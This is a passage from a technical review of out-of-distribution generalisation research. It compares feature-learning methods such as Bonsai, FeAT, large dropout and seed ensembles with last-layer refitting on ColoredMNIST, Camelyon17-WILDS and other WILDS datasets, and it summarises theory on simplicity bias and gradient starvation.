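2. Split the training examples into those the network classifies correctly and those it gets wrong.
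3. Train a new network from random weights, so as to minimise the highest average loss on any group.
4. Split the data again according to the new network's mistakes, add the two new groups to the old ones, and return to step 3 for a fixed number of rounds.
5. Record every network's predictions on the training data. Train one final network to reproduce them all, with shared features and a separate last layer for each earlier network. This step is called distillation.
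6. Discard these last layers, and fit a new one on the shared features.

ColoredMNIST shows why this can work. The first network mostly follows colour, so colour agrees with the label in nearly all the examples it gets right and disagrees in nearly all the examples it gets wrong. A second network that also followed colour would fail on the examples the first got wrong. Shape agrees with the label about 75% of the time in both groups, so the second network has to use shape to do well on both. Nobody needs to label the colour of the digits or say which domain they came from.

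Some other methods look for the second-easiest feature to learn, on the assumption that the easiest one is spurious. Zhang and colleagues tested one of them on a version of the task in which shape predicts the label better than colour does. That method scored 51.0% on the target, while IRM with Bonsai features scored 80.3%. Bonsai keeps the features from every round, so the right one can come from any round.

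FeAT (feature augmented training) is the method proposed in *Understanding and Improving Feature Learning for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*. Bonsai trains a new network in each round and merges them at the end, whereas FeAT keeps extending the same network:

1. Train the network on all the source data for a fixed number of steps.
2. Put the examples it classifies correctly into a retention set and the others into an augmentation set, and save the current last layer.
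3. Attach a new, random last layer and continue training the features with the loss below.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until a round finds no new useful features or ruins the old ones, and discard that round.
5. Average the last layers from the remaining rounds.

In round k, the loss in step 3 is

max_{D∈A} L_D(w_k·Φ) + λ Σ_{i<k} L_{R_i}(w_i·Φ)

where L_D is the average loss on the set D. A contains the full training set and all the augmentation sets so far, and R_i is the retention set from round i, with its saved last layer w_i. The first term rewards features that help with past mistakes. The second term penalises changes that make the old last layers stop working. The experiments use a lighter version that keeps only the latest sets and the latest saved last layer.

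The accuracies on ColoredMNIST after each round show the method at work:

| Round | Training data | Latest retention set | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.1% | – | 11.1% |
| 2 | 71.9% | 88.1% | 70.6% |
| 3 | 84.9% | 43.8% | 10.1% |

After round 1, the network scores almost exactly what colour alone would give (85% and 10%). After round 2, it scores close to the 75% that shape gives. In round 3, it relies on colour again and loses much of what it had retained, so FeAT depends on stopping at the right time.

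### Frozen features on coloured digits

The FeAT paper then compared three sets of frozen features on ColoredMNIST: ERM's, Bonsai's and FeAT's. These are source-only tests, in which most of the rules for fitting the last layer compare the two source domains. V-REx penalises differences in loss between the domains, IGA penalises differences in their gradients, and Fishr penalises differences in the variance of those gradients. CLOvE is the calibration method of Wald and colleagues. A network trained without colour scored 72.0%, which serves as the ceiling. Target accuracies were:

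| Rule for the last layer | ERM features | Bonsai features | FeAT features |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 12.4% | 11.2% | 17.3% |
| IRM | 59.8% | 70.3% | 70.6% |
| V-REx | 66.0% | 70.3% | 70.8% |
| Fishr | 67.7% | 68.8% | 70.6% |
| IGA | 62.4% | 70.2% | 67.1% |
| CLOvE | 65.8% | 65.6% | 65.8% |

*Understanding and Improving Feature Learning for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* takes these results to confirm that ERM learns insufficiently good features. With IRM, FeAT features are almost 11 points better than ERM features. But every method in the ERM column uses the same features, and Fishr reaches 67.7% with them. So of the 12 points between IRM on ERM features and the ceiling, about 8 are due to the rule, and only the other 4 could be due to missing features. IRM also varies more on ERM features, with a standard deviation of 4.5 points between runs, compared with 0.7 on FeAT features. Richer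 features seem to help mainly by making it easier for an imperfect rule to find shape.

The first row shows that richer features alone are not enough. An ordinary last layer relies on colour whichever features it is given, and target accuracy stays below 18%.

Training time may also have contributed to the differences. The FeAT network trained for two rounds and the ERM network for the length of one, which the paper says was to prevent overfitting. IRM reached 67.3% when it could change the ERM features as well as the last layer, so most of its shortfall disappeared without any special method for learning richer features.

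On a version of the task where shape agrees with the label 90% of the time and colour 75% or 80%, IRM scored 73.8% on ERM features and 82.3% on FeAT features, with a ceiling of 86.6%. Fishr, the better rule, scored 82.2% and 84.3%, so the choice of features again made much less difference to it than to IRM.

Zhang and colleagues report even smaller gaps for several rules in their own experiments on ColoredMNIST, where training could still change the features of the network that started from ERM. IRM scored 68.9% from the ERM start and 69.9% on frozen Bonsai features, and Fishr scored 69.2% and 69.4%. But IGA scored 50.7% and 70.0%. They chose all settings by accuracy on the target, including the length of ERM training before the switch to each rule. As they point out, this favours the ERM start, because the wrong length could lower accuracy by more than 20 points. Someone without target data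 might therefore get much lower scores than these from an ERM start.

Another of their experiments shows that networks can lose good features during training. They started six methods, including IRM, from a network that had learned only shape, and used the strongest penalties they had considered. Target accuracy still fell as the networks gradually shifted towards using colour. Even when training began at the right solution, the penalties were too weak to keep the networks there, which helps explain why freezing Bonsai features usually improved the results.

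### The same task or a new one?

The largest gains in this line of work come from transfer to new classes, which is a harder demand than Rosenfeld and colleagues had in mind. A network can classify ImageNet perfectly without distinguishing two species that ImageNet puts in the same class, but it may have to distinguish them on iNaturalist. Domain generalisation changes the images but keeps the same classes, so poor transfer to iNaturalist doesn't show that the same features would fail on sketches or paintings of ImageNet's own classes.

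Researchers use the term "out-of-distribution" for both demands. *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy* (2025), for example, treats CIFAR-100 as an out-of-distribution dataset for networks trained on CIFAR-10, although the two datasets have different classes. A linear probe for CIFAR-100, like the one in the weight-decay experiment, may reveal little about how well a network would recognise the original ten classes under new conditions.

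Zhang and Bottou (2024), in *Finetuning with Very-large Dropout*, moved to a setting much closer to the original debate. They fine-tuned an ImageNet network on three domains of a dataset and tested it on the fourth, with no target data. At each training step, they set a random 90% of the features in the last hidden layer to zero and multiplied the rest by ten. A classifier that relied on one feature would lose it in nine steps out of ten, so the network has to spread its predictions over many features, including redundant ones. With a ResNet-50, the average accuracies on unseen domains were:

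| Dataset | ERM | With 90% dropout |
|---|---|---|
| VLCS | 78.3% | 80.1% |
| Office-Home | 71.4% | 73.6% |
| PACS | 87.3% | 88.5% |
| Terra Incognita | 51.0% | 53.9% |

The average gain is 2.0 points. Averaging the weights of several snapshots from one run gained 0.9 points, and averaging networks from six runs gained only 0.3. With a large vision transformer, dropout gained 0.9 points. These gains are far smaller than those on iNaturalist, and far smaller than the 10 to 15 points that Rosenfeld and colleagues gained by refitting the last layer, though they used target labels to refit it.

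The dropout gain may not come from better features. Zhang and Bottou note that, for a linear model, dropout has the same effect as a penalty on large weights. It may therefore work partly by giving the network a better last layer. They argue that fine-tuning mostly uses features the pretrained network already contains and creates few new ones. Their evidence is that the benefit of dropout depends on pretraining. It fell to 0.6 points when the ImageNet network had been trained with less varied image augmentation, and the best dropout rate was about zero when they trained a network on VLCS from random weights. If they are right, the useful features were present before fine-tuning, and ordinary fine-tuning didn't make full use of them. That is closer to the view of Rosenfeld and colleagues than the phrase "not rich enough" suggests.

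A gain from richer features shows that ERM's features were incomplete, but they may still have been good enough for the purpose. On CIFAR-10, for example, the features of a single ImageNet network gave 90.6% accuracy, and adding those of nine more networks raised it by 3 points. ERM features left much more room for improvement in detecting tumours at an unseen hospital, the setting in which Zhang and colleagues made their original objection.

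### Tests from 2025 and 2026

*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (Yunis, 2026) confirmed on images that several networks with different seeds give much better features for new data than one larger network. A loss that pushes the networks to differ in which images they represent as similar gave substantially better results than random seeds. In language modelling, however, neither this loss nor several other ways of making networks differ did better than random seeds.

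Yunis also points out that runs with different seeds all have the same preference for simple features. If the shortcut is easy enough, every run will learn it, and joining the runs won't recover the features they all missed. The thesis illustrates this with images that combine a digit and a photograph, like those of Shi and colleagues. Ordinary networks ignore the photograph. To get different features, Yunis trains a network, finds the directions in its weight matrices that most affect its output, and trains again while blocking updates along those directions. After several rounds, the networks' middle layers held substantially more information about the photographs. On larger image networks, though, this method was no better than changing the seed.

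The 2025 paper *Facts in Stats* found a clear case of missing features in language models. It trained models on text that states facts within templates, and varied how diverse the text was. After training on text with little diversity, the researchers froze everything except the last layer and refitted that layer on diverse text, but performance barely improved. When they did the reverse, refitting the last layer on text with little diversity while keeping features learned from diverse text, performance was perfect. It fell again when they continued training the whole network on the less diverse text.

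Hill and colleagues found the opposite on their four benchmarks, where the balance of the data mattered much more in the refit than in feature training. Pretraining may explain the difference. Their networks had been pretrained on large, varied collections of images or text before they were trained on the unbalanced data, whereas *Facts in Stats* varied the diversity of the pretraining text.

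## Tests on an unseen hospital and other real-world shifts

Zhang and colleagues based their objection on Camelyon17-WILDS, a tumour-detection dataset. It is one of ten datasets in *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a benchmark of shifts that arise in practice. The dataset differs from the everyday photographs of the 2022 experiment in its subject and in that researchers usually train on it from random weights.

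### The dataset and its baseline

The data come from 50 microscope slides of lymph node tissue from breast cancer patients, ten from each of five hospitals in the Netherlands. Koh and colleagues cut the slides into about 450,000 patches of 96 × 96 pixels. The task is to predict whether the central 32 × 32 pixels of a patch contain any tumour. Half of the patches in each part of the dataset have tumour in that central region, so guessing gives 50% accuracy.

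Koh and colleagues trained a DenseNet-121, a common convolutional network, with ten random seeds. The table shows the average ERM accuracy, with the standard deviation over seeds:

| Part of the dataset | Slides | Patches | ERM accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 30, from three hospitals | 302,436 | – |
| Source validation | The same 30 | 33,560 | 93.2% (±5.2) |
| Validation hospital | 10, from a fourth hospital | 34,904 | 84.9% (±3.1) |
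| Test hospital | 10, from a fifth hospital | 85,054 | 70.3% (±6.4) |

The fifth hospital is the test hospital because its patches look the most distinctive. Laboratories dye tissue to make the cells visible, and earlier work on similar data suggests that the hospitals differ mainly in this staining. Tumour and normal patches are equally common at every source hospital, so knowing which hospital a patch came from does not help to predict its label. The shift is therefore unlike the one in ColoredMNIST, where colour itself is a shortcut. A more likely problem is that networks use colour as one sign of tumour, and the same colour means something different under another laboratory's dye.

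Accuracy at the test hospital varies unusually widely between networks that differ only in their random seed, often enough to put them many points apart. Accuracy at the validation hospital gives little indication of this spread and can even be misleading. CORAL, which matches feature distributions across the source hospitals, beat ERM on the source validation patches (95.4%) and at the validation hospital (86.2%), but scored only 59.5% at the test hospital. Koh and colleagues conclude that some networks do well everywhere, but that researchers can't reliably identify them from the training and validation data. They ask researchers to report ten seeds for this dataset instead of the usual three.

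All of these numbers also depend on a single test hospital with ten slides. A standard deviation over seeds does not include the uncertainty from that choice.

### The 2022 rebuttal

Zhang and colleagues trained DenseNet-121 networks by ERM with five seeds, froze the features, and fitted new last layers on the three source hospitals. They did the same with features from Bonsai, their method for forcing a network to learn additional features. The table gives accuracy at the test hospital when they used the validation hospital to choose the settings:

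| Rule for the last layer | ERM features | Bonsai features, two rounds | Bonsai features, three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | – | 78.6% (±2.6) | 73.3% (±5.3) |
| IRM | 70.7% (±10.0) | 79.1% (±2.1) | 75.5% (±3.8) |
| V-REx | 70.6% (±10.0) | 79.5% (±2.7) | 75.1% (±5.3) |
| CLOvE | 69.2% (±9.5) | 78.6% (±2.6) | 73.2% (±7.1) |

There is no result for an ordinary last layer refitted on frozen ERM features, but the original ERM networks, which already have such a layer, scored 70.2%. With settings chosen on source data instead, all three rules scored 69.6% on ERM features, and all four scored about 78% on two-round Bonsai features.

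Zhang and colleagues conclude from this that the ERM representation is "not rich enough" on Camelyon17. Their results do show that the features matter here. Changing the features moves accuracy by 8 or 9 points, while changing the rule moves it by a point or two at most on either ERM or two-round Bonsai features. An ordinary last layer does as well as the specialised ones, which surprised Zhang and colleagues and is the opposite of what happened on ColoredMNIST.

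The evidence for the gap of 8 or 9 points is weaker than the averages suggest. With five seeds and a standard deviation of 10 points, the average for ERM features has a standard error of about 4.5 points, so the gap is less than two standard errors. The evidence is stronger for the reduction in spread, from about 10 points to less than 3.

Adding more features did not always help, as a third round of Bonsai lowered accuracy by about 4 or 5 points. The network from that round scored 61.8% by itself, compared with 66.6% for the first-round network and 73.2% for the second. Zhang and colleagues suggest that its features are less predictive, and that fitting them into a network of the same size makes the final distillation harder. Two-round Bonsai beats all three networks, so its advantage comes from combining features and not from a single good round.

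Further training on the same source data removed part of the richer features' advantage. An ordinary ERM fit on the two-round Bonsai features reached 78.6% when they were frozen but 74.7% when training could still change them.

### A difference in weight decay

The comparison is not fully controlled, because Zhang and colleagues trained the ERM networks with a weight decay of 0.01 but used 0.000001 for the Bonsai distillation. Experiments on CIFAR-10 showed that weight decay can remove features that would be useful on new data.

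In an appendix to the same paper, Bonsai's frozen features with an ordinary last layer scored 75.5% (±7.4) at the test hospital when the distillation used a weight decay of 0.01, against 78.6% (±2.6) with the lower value. About a third of Bonsai's advantage over ERM and much of its stability therefore depend on the lower weight decay. Zhang and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy to poorer distillation, since the distilled network agreed with the earlier networks on 94.9% of held-out source patches at the higher weight decay, compared with 97.4% at the lower. They may be right, but there is no ERM run with the lower weight decay for comparison.

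*Understanding and Improving Feature Learning for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, the FeAT paper, comes closer to such a run. It trained ERM on Camelyon17 with no weight decay, a smaller step size and ten seeds, and got 74.3% (±6.0). It also ran Bonsai, whose advantage largely vanished. In the table, each row is a training method applied from three starting points:

| Training method | From ERM features | From Bonsai features | From FeAT features |
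|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 74.3% | 74.0% | 77.8% |
| GroupDRO | 76.1% | 72.8% | 80.4% |
| IRM | 75.7% | 73.6% | 78.0% |
| V-REx | 71.6% | 76.4% | 75.1% |
| IRMX | 73.5% | 64.8% | 76.9% |

IRMX combines the penalties of IRM and V-REx. Averaged over the five methods, Bonsai is 2 points behind ERM and FeAT is 3 points ahead of it. The standard deviations range from 2.5 to 10 points, so most of the individual differences could be noise.

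The FeAT paper attributes Bonsai's result to unstable feature learning. Its version of Bonsai also used a distillation stage half as long as Zhang and colleagues recommend, because longer distillation led to overfitting in its runs. The two papers report conflicting results for Bonsai on the dataset that was supposed to show its value, and their settings differ too much to tell which result is more typical.

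### Combining networks that differ only in their seed

Zhang and Bottou looked for a simpler way to get a richer representation on Camelyon17. They trained up to 20 ERM networks with different seeds and fitted one last layer on the joined features, again using only the source hospitals. They also distilled each set of networks into a single network of the original size. With an ordinary last layer and settings chosen on source data, the test accuracies were:

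| Number of ERM networks | Features joined | Distilled into one network |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.6% (±9.8) | – |
| 2 | 74.3% (±8.0) | 66.9% (±4.8) |
| 5 | 75.0% (±2.7) | 69.9% (±6.9) |
| 20 | 76.5% (±0.5) | 73.2% (±2.3) |

Joining 20 networks raised the average by 10 points and nearly eliminated the variation. With settings chosen using the validation hospital, the gain was about 6 points, because single networks did better. Bonsai still scored 2 to 3 points higher than the 20 networks and needed much less computation in use. Zhang and Bottou interpret this as suggesting that training should aim directly for diverse features instead of relying on the random seed.

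These results show that a single network's features are a poor basis for a classifier trained only on source data. As with the ImageNet networks, though, the gain may come from averaging out each network's errors rather than from new kinds of features, and the drop in variance is consistent with either explanation.

### A probe with labels from the test hospital

The original claim was based on an oracle probe, but the rebuttal used classifiers trained only on source data. The rebuttal therefore did not test whether a good last layer exists for the unseen hospital.

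The FeAT paper ran such a test in 2023 as a side measurement. It pooled the training patches with patches from the test hospital, split them at random, and fitted a logistic regression on frozen features. Accuracy was 95.1% with ERM features, 95.2% with Bonsai features and 95.3% with FeAT features.

If these numbers are right, all three networks had learned nearly all the features needed, and their source-only results differ because of how easily a classifier fitted on source data can pick out those features. ERM's variation across seeds fell from 6.0 points to 2.0, which also suggests that even the networks that did badly at the test hospital had useful features.

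But 95% is probably too high, because the split is by patch and not by slide, so patches from the same slide can end up on both sides. Koh and colleagues moved their 96-pixel window in steps of 32 pixels, so neighbouring patches share two thirds of their area. A linear classifier on about 1,000 features can't memorise hundreds of thousands of patches, which limits how much this inflates the accuracy, but it can benefit from the split in another way.

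That second way comes from how the classes were balanced. Koh and colleagues kept nearly all tumour patches, then drew normal patches at random until each hospital had equal numbers of both. Slides with large tumours therefore tend to supply mostly tumour patches, and slides with small tumours mostly normal ones. If slides from the same hospital differ a little in colour, a last layer could use colour to partly identify the slide and predict its more common label. This would raise accuracy in a random split but not on a new patient's slide. Koh and colleagues declined to create a test set from the training slides because in practice nobody would have labels for a random sample of a slide's patches but not for the rest.

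It is also unclear which patches the 95% refers to. The test hospital supplies 22% of the pooled data. If the score covers the whole held-out part, 78% of the patches come from the source hospitals, and the network saw many of those patches while learning its features. If the probe gets 99% of the source-hospital patches right, an overall score of 95.1% would mean only about 81% at the test hospital.

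### What a slide-level split suggests

Koh and colleagues ran an experiment that avoids the problem of shared slides. They moved one of the test hospital's ten slides into the training set, retrained the whole network, and tested it on the other nine. On those nine, accuracy was 82.9% (±9.8), compared with 71.0% (±6.3) for ordinary training. The 12-point difference is about three standard errors over ten seeds.

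This shows that much of the drop in accuracy comes from the shift and not from unusually difficult slides. But 82.9% is not an estimate of what the probe would score without shared slides. The added slide contained about 6% of the test hospital's patches and made up less than 2% of the new training set, so it had little influence on the average training loss. The network could also change its features, which a probe can't do. Koh and colleagues think 82.9% probably underestimates what is possible with enough data from the test hospital.

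The target-only refit by Shi and colleagues falls between this result and the probe's 95%, at 86.8%.

A direct test would fit the last layer on the source hospitals plus, say, five slides from the test hospital, and measure accuracy on the remaining five. Without that test, it is uncertain how much of the error comes from the last layer. In the FeAT paper, ERM has a 26% error rate at the test hospital. If the best common last layer reached 95% accuracy there, the choice of last layer would account for about 21 of those 26 percentage points. If it reached only 85%, that choice would account for about 11 points, and the features would account for much of the remaining error. Even 11 points would be a large part of the error on a dataset often cited as the counterexample.

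The rebuttal still matters for a hospital without labelled slides, where the source-only scores are the relevant ones. ERM features from a single run did poorly on those scores in every study.

### Last layers that trade source accuracy for hospital accuracy

The frozen features may permit a much better last layer. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (Teney, Oh and colleagues, 2022) suggests that source data alone can produce a last layer that is better than usual, but that source accuracy is the wrong criterion for choosing it.

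Teney and colleagues took the ten DenseNet-121 networks that Koh and colleagues had trained on Camelyon17 with different seeds. They froze the features and retrained the last layer for between 1 and 10 epochs, with ten new seeds for each network. This gave 1,000 last layers. They then repeated the process with a method that trains 24 last layers g_1, …, g_24 at once and pushes them apart. To the usual classification loss it adds

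λ Σ_x Σ_{i<j} ∇g_i(h) · ∇g_j(h)

where h stands for the frozen features of training patch x, and ∇g_i(h) is the gradient of classifier i's largest output with respect to those features. For a linear classifier this gradient is just the weight vector of the predicted class. The added term is therefore small when the classifiers weight the features in different directions.

For nearly all of the ten networks, ordinary refits of the last layer showed a slight trade-off as the number of epochs varied, with accuracy at the unseen hospital falling as source accuracy rose. The trade-off was much clearer among the deliberately different last layers, some of which had lower source accuracy than any ordinary refit but did better at the hospital. Hospital accuracy also fell, however, when source accuracy became too low.

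The features are fixed within each comparison, so the trade-off must come from the last layer. Teney and colleagues attribute it to spurious features, because a last layer that relies on them more is more accurate on the source data and less accurate on the target data. Choosing the last layer with the best source accuracy therefore rules out the ones that would work best at the new hospital.

Earlier studies had reported no such trade-off, and Teney and colleagues show how those studies could have missed it. They plot only the ordinary last layers trained for ten epochs, with all ten networks together. The points then form a vertical line, with nearly the same source accuracy but widely different accuracy on the unseen hospital, so no trade-off is visible.

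Their results also support part of the case against ERM features. Even with many last layers to choose from, the range of accuracies at the new hospital differs a good deal between the ten networks, while the refitting seed makes little difference. Some training runs evidently produce features that are easier to use there.

The experiment also doesn't give a method for deployment, because finding the better last layers requires labels from the test hospital. A different unseen hospital could help to choose among them, and Koh and colleagues got better results when they chose settings at the validation hospital instead of on source patches. But CORAL's result shows that performance at one hospital can be a very poor predictor of performance at another.

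### How much of the gap is staining?

If staining causes most of the shift, researchers can address it before training. Stain normalisation converts all slides to similar colours. Stain augmentation instead randomly changes the colours of the training patches but keeps their labels. A feature that depends on an exact shade then becomes a less reliable sign of tumour in the training data, so ERM is less likely to use it.

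Koh and colleagues cite earlier work in which specialised stain augmentation closed the gap between source and target accuracy on a variant of the dataset built from the same slides. That variant is harder in one respect, because models train on one hospital and are tested on all the others. The result doesn't transfer directly to the three-hospital split, but it suggests that ERM can learn features good enough for an unseen hospital when its training data contain the right variation.

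ERM's low scores on Camelyon17 come from a deliberately restricted setting, which limits what the rebuttal can show. WILDS has a separate leaderboard for general-purpose methods. These methods may not use colour augmentation or pretrained networks, so that gains from better algorithms don't get mixed up with gains from knowing about dyes. ERM features work badly on a new hospital's images under these rules, but a developer of a real tumour detector has no reason to follow them.

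Khan, Zaidi and colleagues (2025), in *MorphGen*, note that stain augmentation helps more than normalisation alone on slides from other hospitals, but that its strength is hard to set because excessive changes create colours that never occur in real tissue. Their method instead tries to make the network use the shape and arrangement of cell nuclei, as pathologists do. It computes a mask that marks the nuclei in each patch, and trains the network to give a patch and its mask similar features while keeping the features of different patches apart. It also averages the network's weights over the course of training.

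Khan and colleagues report higher accuracy than strong baselines on unseen data from Camelyon17 and two other pathology datasets. They changed the features, the training data and the weight averaging all at once, so their results don't show how much a better last layer on ordinary ERM features could have achieved.

Even a perfect correction for staining would not remove every difference between hospitals. Koh and colleagues mention the age and health of patients and the frequency of cancer subtypes. Diagnostic standards may differ as well, in which case the same image can have different correct labels at different hospitals. *Robust Representation Learning through Explicit Environment Modeling* (Slavutsky and Blei, 2026) deals with this last case. Its model for a yes-or-no label at hospital e is

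P(y = 1 | x, e) = s(β·f(x) + γ_e)

where f(x) stands for the features, β for a last layer shared by all hospitals, s for a function such as the logistic that turns scores into probabilities, and γ_e for an offset specific to the hospital. The offsets come from a normal distribution with mean zero, whose variance is fitted along with the features.

During training, the offsets can account for a hospital's tendency to give more or fewer positive diagnoses, so the features don't have to. The offset of a new hospital is unknown, but Slavutsky and Blei prove that the best yes-or-no prediction there depends only on whether β·f(x) is positive. The deployed model is therefore an ordinary network with a linear last layer, and any gain must come from learning better values for f and β. Slavutsky and Blei report that, in a range of settings, such models outperform methods that look for invariant features.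 Differences in diagnostic standards are probably a minor issue on Camelyon17, where pathologists outlined the tumours themselves, but could matter more for data taken from hospital records.

### Which networks were pretrained

The 2022 probe on everyday images started from networks pretrained on ImageNet. On Camelyon17, Koh and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues trained from random weights, and Teney and colleagues used Koh and colleagues' networks. The FeAT paper follows the WILDS protocol, so its Camelyon17 networks presumably started from random weights too. The original claim and the rebuttal therefore differ in pretraining as well as in the data used for the last layer. Pretraining on pathology slides in particular might change the result.

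The other WILDS datasets differ in this respect. The standard networks for the two text datasets below are versions of DistilBERT, a language model pretrained on general text. For RxRx1, a set of cell images, Koh and colleagues started from a network pretrained on ImageNet. A poor result on these datasets therefore can't be due to a complete lack of pretraining.

### Other shifts in WILDS

The FeAT paper refitted the last layer on four more WILDS datasets. For CivilComments, the measure is accuracy on the worst group of comments. For FMoW, it is accuracy on the worst region of the world, with training on satellite images from before 2013 and testing on images from 2016 onwards. iWildCam tests species recognition at new camera locations, using an F1 score that counts every species equally. The Amazon task is to predict the star rating of product reviews by reviewers who don't appear in training,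 and the measure is accuracy for the reviewer at the 10th percentile.

| Dataset | ERM, no refit | Refit, ERM features | Refit, Bonsai features | Refit, FeAT features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CivilComments | 55.5% | 77.3% | 77.1% | 77.3% |
| FMoW | 33.6% | 42.0% | 43.3% | 43.5% |
| iWildCam | 28.2% | 23.2% | 21.4% | 23.5% |
| Amazon | 51.1% | 48.0% | 46.7% | 49.3% |

For CivilComments and FMoW, the refit used the benchmark's validation data, which the FeAT paper treats as free of the spurious correlation, so it is close to balanced retraining. On CivilComments, an ordinary source-only fit gave 55.5% for ERM, 63.3% for Bonsai and 68.1% for FeAT. The refit raised the ERM result by 22 points and made the three sets of features practically equal. Richer features therefore gave an advantage only when the last layer had to learn from biased data. GroupDRO, which uses the group labels of the training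 data, reduced the difference between ERM and FeAT from 13 points to 2 without a refit on validation data.

The paper also tested how well a last layer could recover the spurious attribute, such as the group mentioned in a comment. The last layer scored 82.2% on ERM features and 79.6% on FeAT features, which the paper interprets as ERM learning more of the spurious correlation. But a classifier doesn't necessarily rely on an attribute that can be recovered from its features, and a balanced refit worked equally well on both sets of features.

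The features themselves could be a larger part of the problem on FMoW. Koh and colleagues got 48.6% accuracy for the worst region when they trained the whole network on a mixture of older and newer images, compared with 32.3% without the newer ones. Refitting gained 8 points, about half as much. The rest may require features that ERM doesn't learn from older images, but a shortage of labels could also be responsible, since the refit had fewer than 20,000 labelled images for 62 types of land use. After refitting, the differences between the three feature sets are no larger than the variation between seeds.

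The drops on iWildCam and Amazon are more likely to come from the refit than from poor ERM features, even though the refit used labelled data from the validation and test domains. The standard procedure did not converge on these two datasets, so the FeAT paper replaced it with another logistic regression. Any refit could return the original last layer. If the new layer does worse at the same task with labels from the target domain, then it was badly fitted, had too few examples, or was optimised for something other than the final measure.

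On iWildCam, all three are plausible. ERM's original last layer learned from about 130,000 photographs, while the validation and test sets together have fewer than 58,000, spread over more than 180 species. Rare species may have only a few examples, yet the F1 score weights them the same as common ones. By contrast, logistic regression minimises the average loss over photographs, most of which show common species.

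The Amazon differences amount to only a few reviews per person. The test set has 100,050 reviews by 1,334 people, or 75 each, so one person's accuracy can only change in steps of 1.33 points. The refitted scores of 46.7%, 48.0% and 49.3% correspond to 35, 36 and 37 correct predictions for the person at the 10th percentile. The fall from 51.1% to 48.0% is a little over two reviews.

Richer features made little difference on these datasets in source-only tests. With an ordinary last layer, FeAT changed the ERM result by between −0.5 and +1.8 points on FMoW, iWildCam, Amazon and RxRx1. Bonsai lowered it by 2.5 points on Amazon and 6 on RxRx1. The RxRx1 task is to identify which of 1,139 genetic treatments a group of cells received, and neither refitting procedure converged on it. Koh and colleagues raised accuracy there from 29.9% to 39.8% by training the whole network partly on images from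 the test batches. Data from the new batches therefore clearly help, but it is unknown whether a new last layer would have been enough.

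## What theory says gradient descent learns

In the experiments so far, some ERM networks encoded the core feature well enough for a new last layer to use it, while others hardly encoded it at all. Several theoretical papers from 2018 to 2024 try to explain such differences by analysing gradient descent, which trains a network by repeatedly moving its weights a small step in the direction that lowers the training loss fastest. Their proofs are for networks much simpler than those in the experiments.

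### Features that training neglects

One line of work concerns simplicity bias, the tendency of trained networks to rely on the simplest feature that predicts the label. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) measures a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs if it uses only that feature. In the paper's smallest example, the first coordinate of the input equals the label, +1 or −1. The second coordinate is 0 for one class and either −1 or +1 for the other, so it also determines the label, but a classifier needs two thresholds to read it. All other coordinates are noise.

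A network with one hidden layer provably comes to rely almost entirely on the first coordinate. The hidden weights on the second coordinate stay close to their random starting size and, with d coordinates, end up smaller than the weights on the first by a factor of roughly √d.

Each hidden unit outputs ReLU(w·x), which is w·x if that is positive and 0 otherwise. The first coordinate dominates w·x, so it almost always determines whether a unit is on, and a unit that is on responds linearly to the second coordinate. For a given value of the first coordinate, a new last layer can therefore apply only one threshold to the second. This limits accuracy to at most 75% in a target domain where the first coordinate is random and −1 and +1 are equally common in the second, even though the second coordinate still determines the label. So part of the information about the complex feature is missing from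 the representation, at least for a linear classifier, and not just unused by the last layer.

Shah and colleagues also joined handwritten 0s and 1s to small photographs of cars and trucks, so that either half of the image determined the label. Four standard image networks reached 100% accuracy using the digits. Swapping the photographs at random left their outputs essentially unchanged, although a network trained on the photographs alone classified 95.4% of them correctly. Because this test measures only outputs, it doesn't show whether the features lacked information about the photograph or the last layer ignored it. Shi, Torr and colleagues refit the last layer on target data, using similar images, and it predicted the photograph's class with only 51.5% accuracy. This suggests that the information was nearly absent from the features.

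Networks can neglect complex features even when those features would improve accuracy. In another dataset, one simple coordinate allowed at most 95% accuracy, while each of the more complex coordinates determined the label perfectly. The networks still used only the simple coordinate and scored 94 to 95% on new data. When Shah and colleagues removed it, the same networks learned the complex coordinates and scored 100%. With the simple coordinate present, training fell short of the ideal run of ERM that Zhang and Bottou describe. The networks fitted between 98% and 99.9% of their training examples, which suggests that they had memorised most of the exceptions to the simple rule. Little training error then remained to drive further learning.

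Features are easy to define in artificial data of this kind, but Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) object that earlier work had no general definition. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, they give a rigorous one for networks with one hidden layer.

A related idea, gradient starvation, describes how a feature that the network learns early can hold back the others. The term comes from *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), which found that the most frequent features slow down the learning of rarer ones. Let m = y·f(x) be the network's output for an example, counted as positive if the prediction is right. With the logistic loss, the influence of that example on the next training step is proportional to

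1 / (1 + exp(m))

For an example with margin m, the gradient of the logistic loss with respect to m has magnitude 1/(1 + e^m), which is 0.5 at m = 0 and 0.007 at m = 5. Once colour alone gives most examples a large margin, those examples hardly affect the weights, and the network has little signal left for learning shape.

*Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues, 2020) proved a version of this for extremely wide networks, whose features barely change from their random starting state. If two features are coupled and one is stronger, strengthening it further weakens the trained network's response to the other. Because the features stay fixed in this theory, training can reduce the network's use of a feature but can't remove it. The theorem doesn't directly predict the result of a last-layer probe, though, because its "features" are directions in the space of gradients for all the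 network's weights, not the outputs of the last hidden layer.

Their remedy, spectral decoupling, replaces the usual penalty on large weights with a penalty on large outputs:

Σ_i log(1 + exp(−y_i f(x_i))) + (λ/2) Σ_i f(x_i)²

On ColoredMNIST, spectral decoupling raised target accuracy from 23.7% to 68.4% without using the difference between the two source domains. The network still learned colour. On blank images that kept only the colour, it scored 9.4%, the same as with ERM, but its predictions were much less confident. Shape could therefore outweigh colour when the digits were present.

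However, the new loss doesn't itself favour shape. For any kind of image, the penalty doesn't change the sign of the output that minimises the expected loss. With unlimited data and complete optimisation, the network would still follow colour and score 10%. Its actual training accuracy was 70.0%, well below the 85% that colour alone provides, which confirms that training ended at a different solution. Pezeshki and colleagues chose the settings with access to the target domain, and they present the result only as evidence that it is possible to influence which features a network learns.

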